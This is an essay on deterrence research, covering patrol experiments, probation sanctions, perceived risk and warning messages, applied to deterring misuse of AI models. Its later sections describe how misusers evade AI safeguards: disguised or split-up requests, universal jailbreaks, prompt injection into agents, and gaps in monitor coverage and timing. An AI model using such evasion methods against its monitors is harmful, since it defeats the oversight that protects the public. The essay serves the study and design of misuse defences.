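Losing every officer is an extreme change, and for years many American police chiefs and scholars believed that smaller changes made no difference. They relied on an experiment published in 1974, in which the Kansas City police tried to double patrols in five areas and stopped patrolling five others, entering them only to answer calls. Crime didn't change significantly. Sherman and Weisburd reply that the experiment, with only 15 areas, was too small to detect a change. Outdoor robberies rose by 300 percent in the areas that lost their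 patrols, but there were so few robberies that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Their own experiment, in Minneapolis, concentrated on places with enough crime to measure. In that city, 3 percent of addresses produced more than half of all calls to the police. They chose 110 "hot spots", clusters of about 15 addresses each, and picked 55 at random to receive extra patrols for a year from December 1988. The officers came at unpredictable times and often just sat in the car. Observers sent to check that the patrols took place saw a police car 12.8 percent of the time at the hot spots with extra patrols and 4.5 percent of the time at the rest.

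*General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"* (1995), the published account of the trial, reports that crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent and that observers saw disorder half as often as at the other hot spots. Sherman and Weisburd's preliminary figures show that calls about minor offences, such as fights and vandalism, fell by 16 percent. Calls about serious crimes fell by 5 percent, which could be chance, although robbery reports alone fell by over 20 percent.

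The trial's extra patrols shrank in summer, when calls surged and officers went on holiday. CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment*, an official profile of the trial, reports that the researchers analysed four different periods and judged the one ending on 31 July the most suitable. Choosing among periods could exaggerate the effect, but even the low end of the range is a reduction.

The extra police seemed to have an effect even when they were away. At this early stage of the analysis, Sherman and Weisburd could see no difference in disorder between times when officers were present and times when they weren't. The fall in crime calls also lasted about six weeks after the department cut the patrols back. People were evidently acting on the risk they perceived, and they took a while to notice that the police had gone.

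Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, used terrorism alerts as a different way around the problem that cities hire more police when crime rises. Between March 2002 and July 2003 the US government raised its terrorism alert to the second-highest level four times, and each time Washington's police put more officers on the streets for reasons unrelated to the city's crime rate. Crime in the city fell by about seven offences a day, or 6.6 percent. Around the National Mall, where the police had most to protect, it fell by about 15 percent. A drop in tourism can't explain this, because midday ridership on the city's trains fell by less than 3 percent.

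The police wouldn't confirm how many more officers they deployed, but Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that longer shifts raised the number on duty by half. If so, 10 percent more police on the street means about 3 percent less crime.

Hiring 10 percent more officers may not raise the chance of arrest by 10 percent, and it doesn't cost the same as lengthening sentences, so this result can't be compared directly with the 1.2 percent that Roodman calculated for longer sentences in California. Roodman therefore compares the two in terms of money. He attributes about $300 million a year of California's prison spending to the extra time that third-strike prisoners serve, and estimates that spending it on police instead would prevent about 19,000 crimes a year. Becker's case for severity assumed that it was the cheap option, which is true of fines but much less true of 22-year prison terms.

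A police presence can also have a very local effect. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded blocks with Jewish and Muslim institutions. Klick and Tabarrok cite a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who found that car theft fell by 75 percent on those blocks and hardly changed one or two blocks away.

Pooled results suggest that the Minneapolis result was not due to chance. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026), a reprinted meta-analysis, gives an average reduction in crime of 16 percent. Earlier reviews had reported a smaller effect, which the analysts attribute to a standard statistical measure that misleads when researchers compare places rather than people. In *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, which pools 56 studies, the largest effects came from programmes that worked with the community and tried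 to change conditions at hot spots. If the police get a landlord to board up an empty house where dealers meet, crime may fall without anyone becoming more afraid of arrest. Some of the reduction that researchers credit to certainty of punishment may therefore come from denying people the opportunity to offend.

### Sentinels and apprehension agents

Nagin describes police as both apprehension agents, who catch people after a crime, and sentinels, whose presence prevents crime, like that of a guard at a jeweller's door. He thinks most of the deterrence from policing comes from the sentinel role. Studies of rapid response to emergency calls found that it didn't lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call well after the crime, when the offender has gone. He also doesn't see strong evidence that arresting offenders deters other people, as distinct from taking the offenders off the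 street.

Reviewers at an AI company who read a flagged conversation and close the account days later are acting as apprehension agents. A classifier that blocks a request immediately is more like a sentinel, if would-be misusers know it is there.

Sentinels are hard to credit because the crimes they prevent leave no record. Suppose a town has 100 jewellers. A thief has a 50 percent chance of being caught at the 90 shops with guards and a 5 percent chance at the ten without, so thieves rob only the ten. The police then make an arrest in about one robbery in twenty, which makes them look ineffective, although the average risk across all 100 shops is over 45 percent. If the town dismissed the guards because they never caught anyone, robberies would soon increase.

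Nagin therefore rejects arrests per reported crime as a measure of the risk that offenders face, because it leaves out every opportunity that someone considered and turned down. A count of banned accounts has the same weakness. A drop in bans may mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that more are escaping notice.

### The penalty that has to follow

A guard who never acted on the thefts he saw would soon stop deterring them. David Weisburd, Tomer Einat and Matthew Kowalski (2008) tested what a credible penalty adds in a trial of 198 people on probation in New Jersey who owed court-ordered payments and seemed able to pay. One group received the usual treatment, in which the authorities seldom acted on non-payment alone. A second group received a formal notice of violation that threatened them with jail. A third received the same notice along with compulsory community service and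 help finding work.

Roodman reports that 13 percent of the group with the usual treatment paid in full, compared with 39 percent of those who received only the notice and 34 percent of those who received the notice and everything else. The threat of jail increased payment, and the additions made no detectable difference.

Weisburd and his colleagues called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin thinks it significant that they did not call it the miracle of certainty. The penalty had to be something people disliked, but a short time in jail was enough. The trial can't show how mild a penalty could be and still work, because no group faced one that was certain but trivial.

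A programme in Hawaii came closer to testing that. Judge Steven Alm was tired of people on probation failing one drug test after another without consequence. Under his scheme, HOPE, they phoned a hotline every morning to find out whether they had a test that day, and anyone who failed immediately went to jail for a short stay. In a randomised trial, 13 percent of people assigned to HOPE failed a drug test in the first year, against 46 percent of those on ordinary probation. Other places then copied HOPE. The table gives Roodman's figures for the share of people arrested in each trial.

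| Trial | Length of follow-up | Ordinary probation | Swift, certain sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Hawaii | 76 months | 47% | 42% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

The later programmes punished most violations, and quickly, so poor execution is not an obvious explanation. Alm blamed departures from his model and insisted that HOPE had never relied on sanctions alone. In Hawaii, the effect may have faded partly because about a third of the comparison group eventually entered HOPE. Roodman suspects that many offenders are too poor, addicted or ill to respond much to a threat, however certain.

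These trials are an awkward precedent for AI companies, because the probation offices' approach worked very well in one place but barely at all in five others. A company that closes every account it catches being misused is taking roughly the same approach, imposing a mild sanction almost every time it detects an offense.

Police can also combine certainty with severity. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, they called members of violent gangs to meetings and warned that if any member committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every available legal penalty. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, pooled 50 evaluations of similar programmes and found 23 percent less crime than in the comparison groups. In the nine randomised trials, the reduction was 16 percent. The programmes also offer social services and enlist the community, so it is unclear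 how much of the reduction comes from the threat. Braga and his co-authors call for more research on how the programmes work.

The mechanisms are also uncertain for crime outside gangs. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025) lists 13 ways in which punishment could influence offending, eight of which would increase it, and describes the evidence on many of them as mixed and inconclusive.

### Common crimes and rare ones

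Nearly all of this research concerns common crime. In the Washington study, theft, burglary and car theft made up more than three quarters of the 55,882 recorded offences, and homicide made up well under 1 percent. The extra police were on the streets because of the threat of terrorism, but the effect Klick and Tabarrok could measure was on car thieves and burglars. The Minneapolis results rest largely on calls about fights, vandalism and the like, and the New Jersey trial dealt with unpaid debts.

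Researchers have little choice but to study common crimes, because they need hundreds or thousands of offences to detect a change of 10 percent. Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for this, and even the separate research on hijacking and terrorism has far fewer cases than studies of common crime.

The finding may not carry over from common crimes to rare ones. Andenas thought that the effect of the criminal law varies a lot with the kind of offence. When an act is wrong only because the law forbids it, such as a parking violation, people obey mostly because of the penalty. When nearly everyone already finds the act abhorrent, conscience and the fear of other people's judgment would restrain most people without any law, at least for a while. Those restraints have already failed with someone who is seriously considering mass murder. The studies of car thieves and probationers include few such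 people, if any, and the Italian pardon, which released more than a third of the country's prisoners, excluded those convicted of terrorism.

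## How people judge their risk of being caught, offline and online

Monitoring deters would-be offenders only if it changes how likely they think they are to be caught, and if that belief changes what they do. A hidden camera may catch thieves, but it can't deter a thief who doesn't know it is there. By 1998, surveys had mostly found that people who think punishment is likelier or harsher report committing fewer crimes. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, explained that governments can use this finding only if their policies can change what people think. Nagin complained that researchers knew next to nothing about how people form these beliefs or how fast they adjust them.

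### What people know about punishment

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested whether people perceive punishment as more certain, severe or swift where it actually is. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States, asked about punishment for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official data. Of the 20 estimates, five for each crime, two showed that people perceived more punishment where there was more of it, one showed that they perceived less, and 17 showed no significant relation.

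If police catch 10 percent of burglars in one county and 20 percent in another, but burglars in both guess 15 percent, the second county removes more burglars from the streets but deters no more of them. Kleck (2016), in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, argues that such gaps between perceived and actual risk undermine all research that compares punishment levels with crime rates, because that research assumes perceptions follow the facts. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, report that no study testing this assumption had supported it. However, the link may be weak rather than absent, since Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, found a positive correlation between young men's beliefs about arrest and local official figures.

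These surveys seem to conflict with the policing experiments, in which crime fell when officers became more visible. A likely explanation is that people don't know the average for their county but do notice the enforcement they see around them. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, concludes from a review of the research that people know the penalties only imperfectly but are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially of things they do themselves. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, cite a study in which drivers and highway patrol officers agreed almost exactly on how the risk of a ticket rises with speed. A driver may think that risk is 10 percent when it is 40 and still know that it's higher at 90 miles an hour than at 75. Criminologists still disagree about what the mismatch in the telephone surveys means. *Reassessing the missing link in general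 deterrence research* describes one camp that sees it as a challenge to deterrence theory and another that considers it uninformative.

On either view, if an AI company doubles its detection rate without anyone noticing, it will catch more people but won't deter any more.

### Learning from getting caught and getting away with it

Offenders know more than the public about the risk of being caught because they have committed crimes and seen whether they were arrested. Much of what researchers know about how offenders learn this risk comes from a study that followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a conviction, usually for a felony. The study interviewed them repeatedly about their crimes, their arrests and the risks they perceived. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, used these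 interviews to measure how much an arrest changes an offender's estimate of the risk. Someone who committed one crime and was arrested put the chance of getting caught 6.3 percent higher than if they had not been arrested.

Bayesian learning means combining a prior belief with new evidence, weighting each by how much information it contains. Suppose a thief thinks she has a 30 percent chance of getting caught, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen three out of ten thefts end in arrest. She then steals five times without being caught. Her tally is now three arrests in 15 thefts, so her estimate falls to 20 percent. If the police catch her on the next attempt, the tally becomes four in 16, or 25 percent. The arrest raises her estimate, but it is still below the 30 percent she believed before her first theft.

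A veteran with the same 30 percent belief, based on 100 thefts, would raise it only to 31 in 101 after an arrest, an increase of less than one percentage point. Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders responded less to an arrest than novices did. Early arrests may therefore deter more than later ones.

What people learn from an arrest also carries over only partly from one kind of crime to another. Young people arrested for an aggressive crime, such as assault, raised their estimates of the risk of being caught for both aggressive crimes and crimes that bring in money, though perhaps a little more for aggressive ones. An AI user who loses an account over a phishing email might become somewhat more wary of asking about pathogens.

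The effect of raising someone's estimate seems to depend on where it started. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) summarises an analysis of the same young people. Among those who put their risk below 30 percent, a higher perceived risk was not associated with less offending. Between 30 and 90 percent, the likelihood of offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90 percent it fell much faster. In Becker's model, by contrast, doubling the risk from 5 to 10 percent doubles the expected punishment, so it should deter at least some people. If the threshold is real, the thief's five thefts without being caught made her bolder and also moved her into the range where somewhat better policing no longer affects her.

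These are correlations among self-reported beliefs and crimes, and the 30 percent threshold may not hold in every setting. The threshold also applies to the risk offenders perceive, so a low true rate of detection can still deter people who overestimate it. Tyler (2024), a social psychologist at Yale, argues in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a paper for a US defence research programme, that law enforcement depends heavily on such overestimates. These overestimates tend not to last. In Tyler's example, offences fell after a publicised crackdown on drunk driving until drivers realised that the true risk was still low. Sherman, one of the researchers behind the Minneapolis experiment, named this "initial deterrence decay", and Nagin notes that it typically begins while the crackdown is still under way.

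People also learn from those around them. Lochner found that young men who offended without being arrested lowered their estimate of their risk of arrest, while those who were arrested raised it, and that a sibling's record of crimes and arrests had a similar effect.

### When the risk is unclear

The thief may also be more or less sure of her estimate of the chance of being caught. Suppose you win $50 for drawing a red ball from an urn and lose $40 for drawing a blue one. In the first urn, half the balls are red. In the second, the mix is unknown, and every mix is equally likely. Both bets are worth $5 on average, yet most people prefer the first. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this aversion to ambiguity in 1961, and criminologists later wondered whether it could deter crime. Police who turn up unpredictably might discourage more people than police who keep to a schedule, at no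 extra cost.

The effect of being unsure about the odds of getting caught seems to depend on how high people already think those odds are. In *On ambiguity in perceptions of risk*, Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011) surveyed college students about hypothetical choices and also used interviews with young offenders. For some crimes, uncertainty strengthened the deterrent for people who thought detection unlikely and weakened it for those who thought detection likely.

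Barnum and Nagin explain the reversal with a driver who will speed as long as the risk of a ticket is below some threshold, say 30 percent. If he is fairly sure that the risk is between 15 and 25 percent, he speeds. If he knows only that it is between 0 and 40 percent, his best guess is still 20, but a quarter of the range is now above his threshold and he may slow down. The effect is the opposite when his best guess is 40 percent. If he is confident that the risk is between 35 and 45 percent, he doesn't speed. If it could be anything from 20 to 60 percent, a quarter of the range is below his threshold and he may speed.

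Barnum and Nagin tested whether drivers are less willing to speed when they are unsure of their risk of being caught. They showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car speeding on a highway, then asked them to estimate the chance of a ticket and rate how sure they were of that estimate. The drivers were generally less willing to speed when they were less sure, and this effect was stronger when they thought the risk was low than when they thought it was high. However, answering questions about a video isn't the same as driving, and an earlier survey that Barnum and Nagin discuss found no separate effect of being unsure.

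For AI companies, the theory suggests that secrecy about monitoring helps deterrence when users think they will probably get away with misuse and harms it when they think they will probably be caught. A company that catches nearly everyone who misuses its models would therefore do better to prove it. But that is difficult to do without explaining how the monitoring works, and companies also have investigations to protect.

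### Offending less or more carefully

A shoplifter who sees a new guard can take one ring instead of three, or come back when the guard is at lunch. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, where an offender keeps offending but changes her behaviour to lower her chance of getting caught.

A jeweller partly succeeds in deterring a thief who steals one ring instead of three, but may not succeed at all if the thief just comes back at lunchtime, when he is harder to catch. Sanchirico describes offenders who likewise spend resources to avoid detection. Someone seeking help with a weapon could ask an AI model for less or disguise the questions better. Asking for less might slow the project down, but a good disguise would only prevent the company from noticing a warning sign.

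Researchers have used computer break-ins to study this experimentally. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up decoy computers for intruders to find. To look realistic, the computers rejected a number of login attempts before letting the intruder in. About half displayed a banner stating that unauthorised use was forbidden, that the system was monitored, and that the institution might give evidence of crimes to the police.

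The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins, then with 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins. Intruders who saw the banner made shorter visits, though they did not leave at once and came back as often as the others. *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary from START, the terrorism research centre that helped fund the work, reports that the banner raised the probability of ending a session sooner by more than 20 percent. Maimon pointed out that an intruder who stays five minutes instead of ten can do much less damage.

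Another trial used a blunter banner, which stated only that the system was under continuous surveillance and that all activity was being recorded. START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015) reports practically no difference in break-ins across the trial's 660 computers, which averaged 4.48 with the banner and 4.44 without it. Once intruders were inside, the banner seemed to restrain only those who had typed no commands on their first visit, if it restrained anyone. Of these, 38 percent typed commands on their second visit if they saw the banner, against 47 percent if they didn't. Among intruders who had already typed commands, 67 percent did so again with the banner and 63 percent without it.

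Comparisons within these subgroups may be biased. Random assignment makes the two sets of computers comparable, but the banner may have influenced who typed commands on the first visit. If it did, the intruders in a subgroup who saw the banner are not comparable with those who didn't. CrimeSolutions reviewed both trials, along with a third trial that found no effect on what intruders did in the system, and rates warning banners "Ineffective". It rates banners that make a system look cared for and supervised "Promising", based on a single study in which intruders typed fewer commands and were less likely to return.

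Intruders often use automated tools to guess passwords, so in some sessions there may have been nobody to read the banner. Maimon also didn't expect the findings to hold for the networks of governments and financial institutions, because these attract more sophisticated hackers. A capable group looking for help with a weapon would presumably be more like those hackers than like the average intruder.

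### Warnings at the door

Warnings have done better where people see them before they start. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) built a fake website that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. They assigned 419 would-be visitors to five groups. One group went straight to the landing page. The other four each saw one warning first, about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of police to trace internet addresses, or the possible illegality of the material. The researchers then counted how many people tried to enter.

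They repeated the design in 2024. A related experiment, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman.

| Decoy site | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography, 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
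| "Barely legal" pornography, 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |
| Free pornography in exchange for an image | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with an added animation |

In the 2021 experiment, the most effective warnings were about illegality and police tracing. Compared with no message, the illegality warning multiplied the odds of turning back by 2.99 and the tracing warning by 2.64. About half the people who saw either warning turned back. The illegality warning did at least as well as the tracing warning, even though it doesn't mention getting caught.

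The follow-up casts more doubt on fear as the explanation. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with two therapeutic messages, like those charities use to encourage people to seek help. All three worked, with odds ratios of 5.02 for the deterrent message and 4.06 and 3.05 for the therapeutic ones. Evidently, a warning can also work by making people stop and think, or by reminding them of something they already believe. But a large minority continued whichever message they saw, and those who turned back may have gone to another site.

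These warnings stopped people and the banners barely did, probably because the warnings came earlier. The intruders had already broken in by the time they saw a banner, while many of the people at the decoy site had probably only clicked on something. An AI company that wants to deter misuse should therefore probably warn users before they have put work into a dangerous project.

For two and a half years from early 2021, Pornhub showed British users a warning when their search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. A year after the warnings began, it added a chatbot with scripted replies that directed these users to a counselling service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, count some 4.4 million warnings and report that such searches declined significantly over the period. Most sessions that triggered the warning once apparently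 did not include another such search. There are no figures from before the warnings began, so it's unclear how much of the decline they caused. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 1,656 requests for information and roughly 68 calls or chats with the service. Scanlan's slides on the evaluation, *reThink Chatbot*, note that the effect diminished over time.

Police have tried both warnings and closures against services that will knock a website offline for a small fee. Ben Collier and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks stopped growing in Britain while police there ran search advertisements telling would-be customers that such attacks are illegal, but kept growing in the United States. The advertisements were cheap and reached people who were just getting curious, though a comparison of two countries can't rule out other reasons for the difference.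 The study also found that closing the services reduced attacks for a time and that court cases had no consistent effect. Anh Vu and colleagues later found in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that, after a much larger international operation, many of the seized services soon returned under new addresses and the fall in attacks did not last.

### What AI users would learn

None of these experiments involved people asking an AI model for dangerous help, so any conclusions about such users are inferences. These users can learn about their risk of being caught in roughly four ways: from refusals, account closures, companies' published threat reports, and other users.

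A refusal is immediate, as Beccaria thought punishment should be. The user can infer from it that the model has recognised the request, but not whether a person will ever look at it. If nothing else happens, the user learns that asking carries no penalty. Suppose a thief who has been arrested for three of ten thefts then has 20 prompts refused without further consequences. If he counts the thefts and prompts together, he would put the risk of a penalty at three in 30, or 10 percent. Refusals may thus make users more certain that the model won't help and less worried about trying.

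Staff review takes time, so a user whose account is already under investigation may feel safer every day. This is bad for deterrence but useful to investigators, who would prefer the user to carry on as usual. When the account is eventually closed, the user may not know which of many conversations caused it.

Closing an account should raise the user's perceived risk more than a refusal does, particularly the first time. But the user can try to open another account, and each week that the new account stays open suggests that the risk is lower. If the user updates as the thief does, starting at 30 percent and getting caught on the first attempt raises the estimate to 36 percent, and three undetected attempts then bring it back below 30. Recognising returning users therefore matters for deterrence as well as for keeping them out.

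Threat reports resemble publicised crackdowns. A reader who had never thought about monitoring may learn from one that staff read flagged conversations and refer some cases to the authorities. The reports describe only the people the company caught, so readers can't tell what share got away. This uncertainty should help deterrence if readers would otherwise assume the risk of being caught is low. The effect will probably fade if users go on to misuse the model without consequences. The telephone surveys by Kleck and his colleagues give little reason to expect published information to reach people who aren't looking for it, though someone planning serious misuse has a motive to look.

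Other users may be the most persuasive source of information about the risk of being caught. If young men revise their estimates of that risk after a sibling's arrest, people in an online forum might do the same when a member reports losing an account. They would also hear from members who got away with it, whose boasts could easily outnumber the reports of failure. A person working alone and in secret would have to rely on prior beliefs and on how the model responds.

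### Obeying without fear

Tyler accepts that deterrence works and that certainty matters most, but thinks officials expect too much of deterrence. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He argues that compliance depends more on legitimacy, which he defines as the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules. This belief makes people feel they ought to obey whether or not anyone is watching. It depends more on whether they consider the procedure fair than on whether they like the outcome. They want a chance to state their case, consistent and unbiased decisions, an explanation, and courteous treatment from someone who seems to care about their needs.

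Much of this evidence correlates people's opinions with their conduct, and people who would obey the law anyway may simply think better of the police. Tyler's point still matters in practice, because a sense of obligation doesn't require the constant surveillance that threats do. Relying heavily on threats may also weaken people's own reasons for obeying. He cites a well-known paper whose title states its argument, "A Fine is a Price". Fair enforcement need not have this effect. In a recent study of hot-spot policing, officers trained in fair treatment both reduced crime and gained legitimacy.

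An AI company could apply this advice by explaining why it closed an account, offering a real appeal, and not treating every virologist as a suspect. This would mostly reach people who would never build a weapon, along with some opportunists who still care about being decent. An ideologically motivated attacker has usually rejected the authorities that made the rules. Tyler concludes that weighing pros and cons is not a main reason people turn to terrorism and that traditional deterrence doesn't end it. He recommends attending to perceived injustice instead, which might keep some people from becoming militants but is largely beyond an AI company's power. A state-backed user may feel a strong obligation to the government that gave the order.

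Legitimacy could matter more for the people around an attacker. Tyler notes that people who see the authorities as legitimate are more willing to report crimes and identify offenders. A laboratory colleague who notices a strange order, or a forum member who sees a worrying post, may be more likely to tell someone after fair treatment than after an unexplained ban.

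## From a flagged prompt to a penalty: how certain the consequences of AI misuse are

Someone caught misusing an AI company's model may lose only their account. For a harsher penalty, someone must also identify the user, the company must refer that person to the authorities, and the authorities must take legal action.

### Six steps from prompt to prosecution

Nobody outside the companies knows how likely each step is, and the companies may not know either. The figures in this table are invented to show how the steps combine. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier steps have happened.

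| Step | Chance | Remaining out of 1,000 misusers |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags the conversation | 0.8 | 800 |
| A reviewer examines it | 0.5 | 400 |
| The company closes the account | 0.9 | 360 |
| Someone identifies the person | 0.3 | 108 |
| The company refers the person to the authorities | 0.2 | About 22 |
| The authorities take legal action | 0.3 | 6 or 7 |

The chance of a ban is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 percent. The chance of legal action is 0.36 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.65 percent. Each step has at least a 20 percent chance of happening, but a misuser is more than 50 times as likely to be banned as to face legal action.

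Better monitoring alone can't make legal action likely. If the company flagged and reviewed every case of misuse and always closed the account, bans would be certain, but the chance of legal action would still be only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent. Doubling the chance of identifying the person would double the chance of legal action without affecting bans.

The probabilities in this chain also differ a lot between users. Someone who disguises requests well might have a 20 percent chance of being flagged instead of 80, which cuts the chance of a ban to 9 percent and the chance of legal action to 0.16 percent. Someone who describes a planned attack from an account in their own name would face much higher odds at nearly every step.

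A long project gives the company more chances to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assumes that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If each of 30 queries had an independent 5 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would be 79 percent. But the queries aren't independent, because a disguise that gets the first one past the classifier will probably work on the second. For this reason Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around the safeguards on most questions in a field while leaving the answers accurate and detailed. The company also admits that someone might get a usable plan in a single session and carry it out without further help, which would leave the monitors only that session in which to detect the misuse.

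### Rare misuse and false alarms

In the table, half the flagged cases never reach a reviewer. This is because nearly everyone who uses an AI model is harmless, so most of the people flagged by even a good classifier are harmless.

Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a week, and in 100 of them someone is seeking help with a weapon. Its classifier flags 80 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. That makes 80 real cases and 99,999 false alarms, so about one flag in 1,250 is real. If each flagged conversation takes five minutes to read, the company needs about 208 full-time reviewers, each of whom will see a real case about once every two and a half weeks. The reviewers would probably start to miss some real cases from boredom alone.

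The company can read just a sample of the flags, make the classifier less sensitive, or add a second check. Suppose a slower and better classifier checks everything the first one flagged, and passes on 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the false alarms. Reviewers then receive a manageable 72 real cases and 1,000 false alarms, or about one real case in 15, but the second classifier misses eight real cases. In practice the second check would help less, because the two classifiers will often make the same mistakes. For example, both are likely to flag a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus spreads.

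The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. A scientist whose question is blocked by mistake may be annoyed but can rephrase it. Closing the scientist's account by mistake may stop their work, and a mistaken referral could lead to a police visit. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic set its classifiers to block a wider margin of requests than on other models, and accepted that they would stop more harmless ones. Banning people on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. In the example above, banning everyone the first classifier flagged would remove 1,250 innocent users for each guilty one. Denial can therefore be much more certain than punishment, even when both rely on the same classifier.

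### How well the monitors perform

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tests a version of this two-stage check on requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe, a very small model that reads the AI model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Because the AI model produces that activity anyway, a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a second language model to read the prompt. The best probes did about as well as the language models. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has put such probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

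Cheap monitoring matters for certainty because a company can afford to run it on everything. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, though new designs partly fixed this. Their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the paper cites work arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

Anthropic's own tests also suggest that a skilled user with good tools is far less likely to be flagged than a careless one. Its roadmap reports that an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system took one or two days, while human hackers had taken weeks or months. The company uses such attacks to find weaknesses before anyone else does.

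A user can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 transcripts built for the purpose. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen such requests to an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. In others, a third party hides an instruction in something the agent reads.

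The monitors that assessed the agent's actions scored 0.95 on the split-up requests and 0.99 on the hidden instructions. This score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on the hidden instructions.

The share of misusers caught depends on how many false alarms the company will accept, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 percent are caught. Pramod and colleagues allowed the monitors to flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, which at ten million conversations a week would mean up to a million false alarms. They note that misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark. They also think their results probably overestimate real safety, because real adversaries can be more inventive.

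The monitors also timed their flags poorly. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, and every monitor did poorly on split-up requests by this standard. A flag at message 71 is too late to protect the passwords but early enough to ban the user, so late flags weaken denial more than punishment. A flag that comes too late for one conversation may still come long before an attack with a weapon that takes months to build.

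All of this assumes that the classifier is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run for eleven months on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the disclosure, puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and explains that their conversations were labeled for internal use. The contractors weren't members of the public, but for most of a year nobody noticed that the first step in the chain had a probability of zero for them.

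### Keeping conversations long enough to investigate

Someone who spreads a project over many sessions and accounts may never have a single conversation that looks alarming. A company can find such a person only by storing conversations and comparing them later. Anthropic changed its approach to this several times in 2025 and 2026.

The safeguards plan that Anthropic published in May 2025 included offline monitoring, in which powerful classifiers search stored conversations for jailbreaks. These classifiers can be larger and slower than ones that have to decide while the user waits. But in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it hadn't found it "actionable enough to prioritize". It also looked for jailbreaks by paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal one and hiring firms to search the hidden parts of the internet where people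 trade them. It had not learned of any publicly known ones since May 2025, though it conceded that it might have failed to get into the private places where they circulate.

This decision was about finding jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic continued to investigate and ban people. But finding a stored conversation in which a jailbreak worked also means finding the user who tried it, so with less searching, someone who gets past the real-time classifier is less likely to be discovered afterwards.

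Anthropic was already reconsidering how long to keep data. According to its roadmap, it finished an internal review in March 2026 and by May had a major project to improve data retention for certain future models. From 9 June, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it kept all prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days. This mainly affected business customers, since consumer plans already stored conversations.

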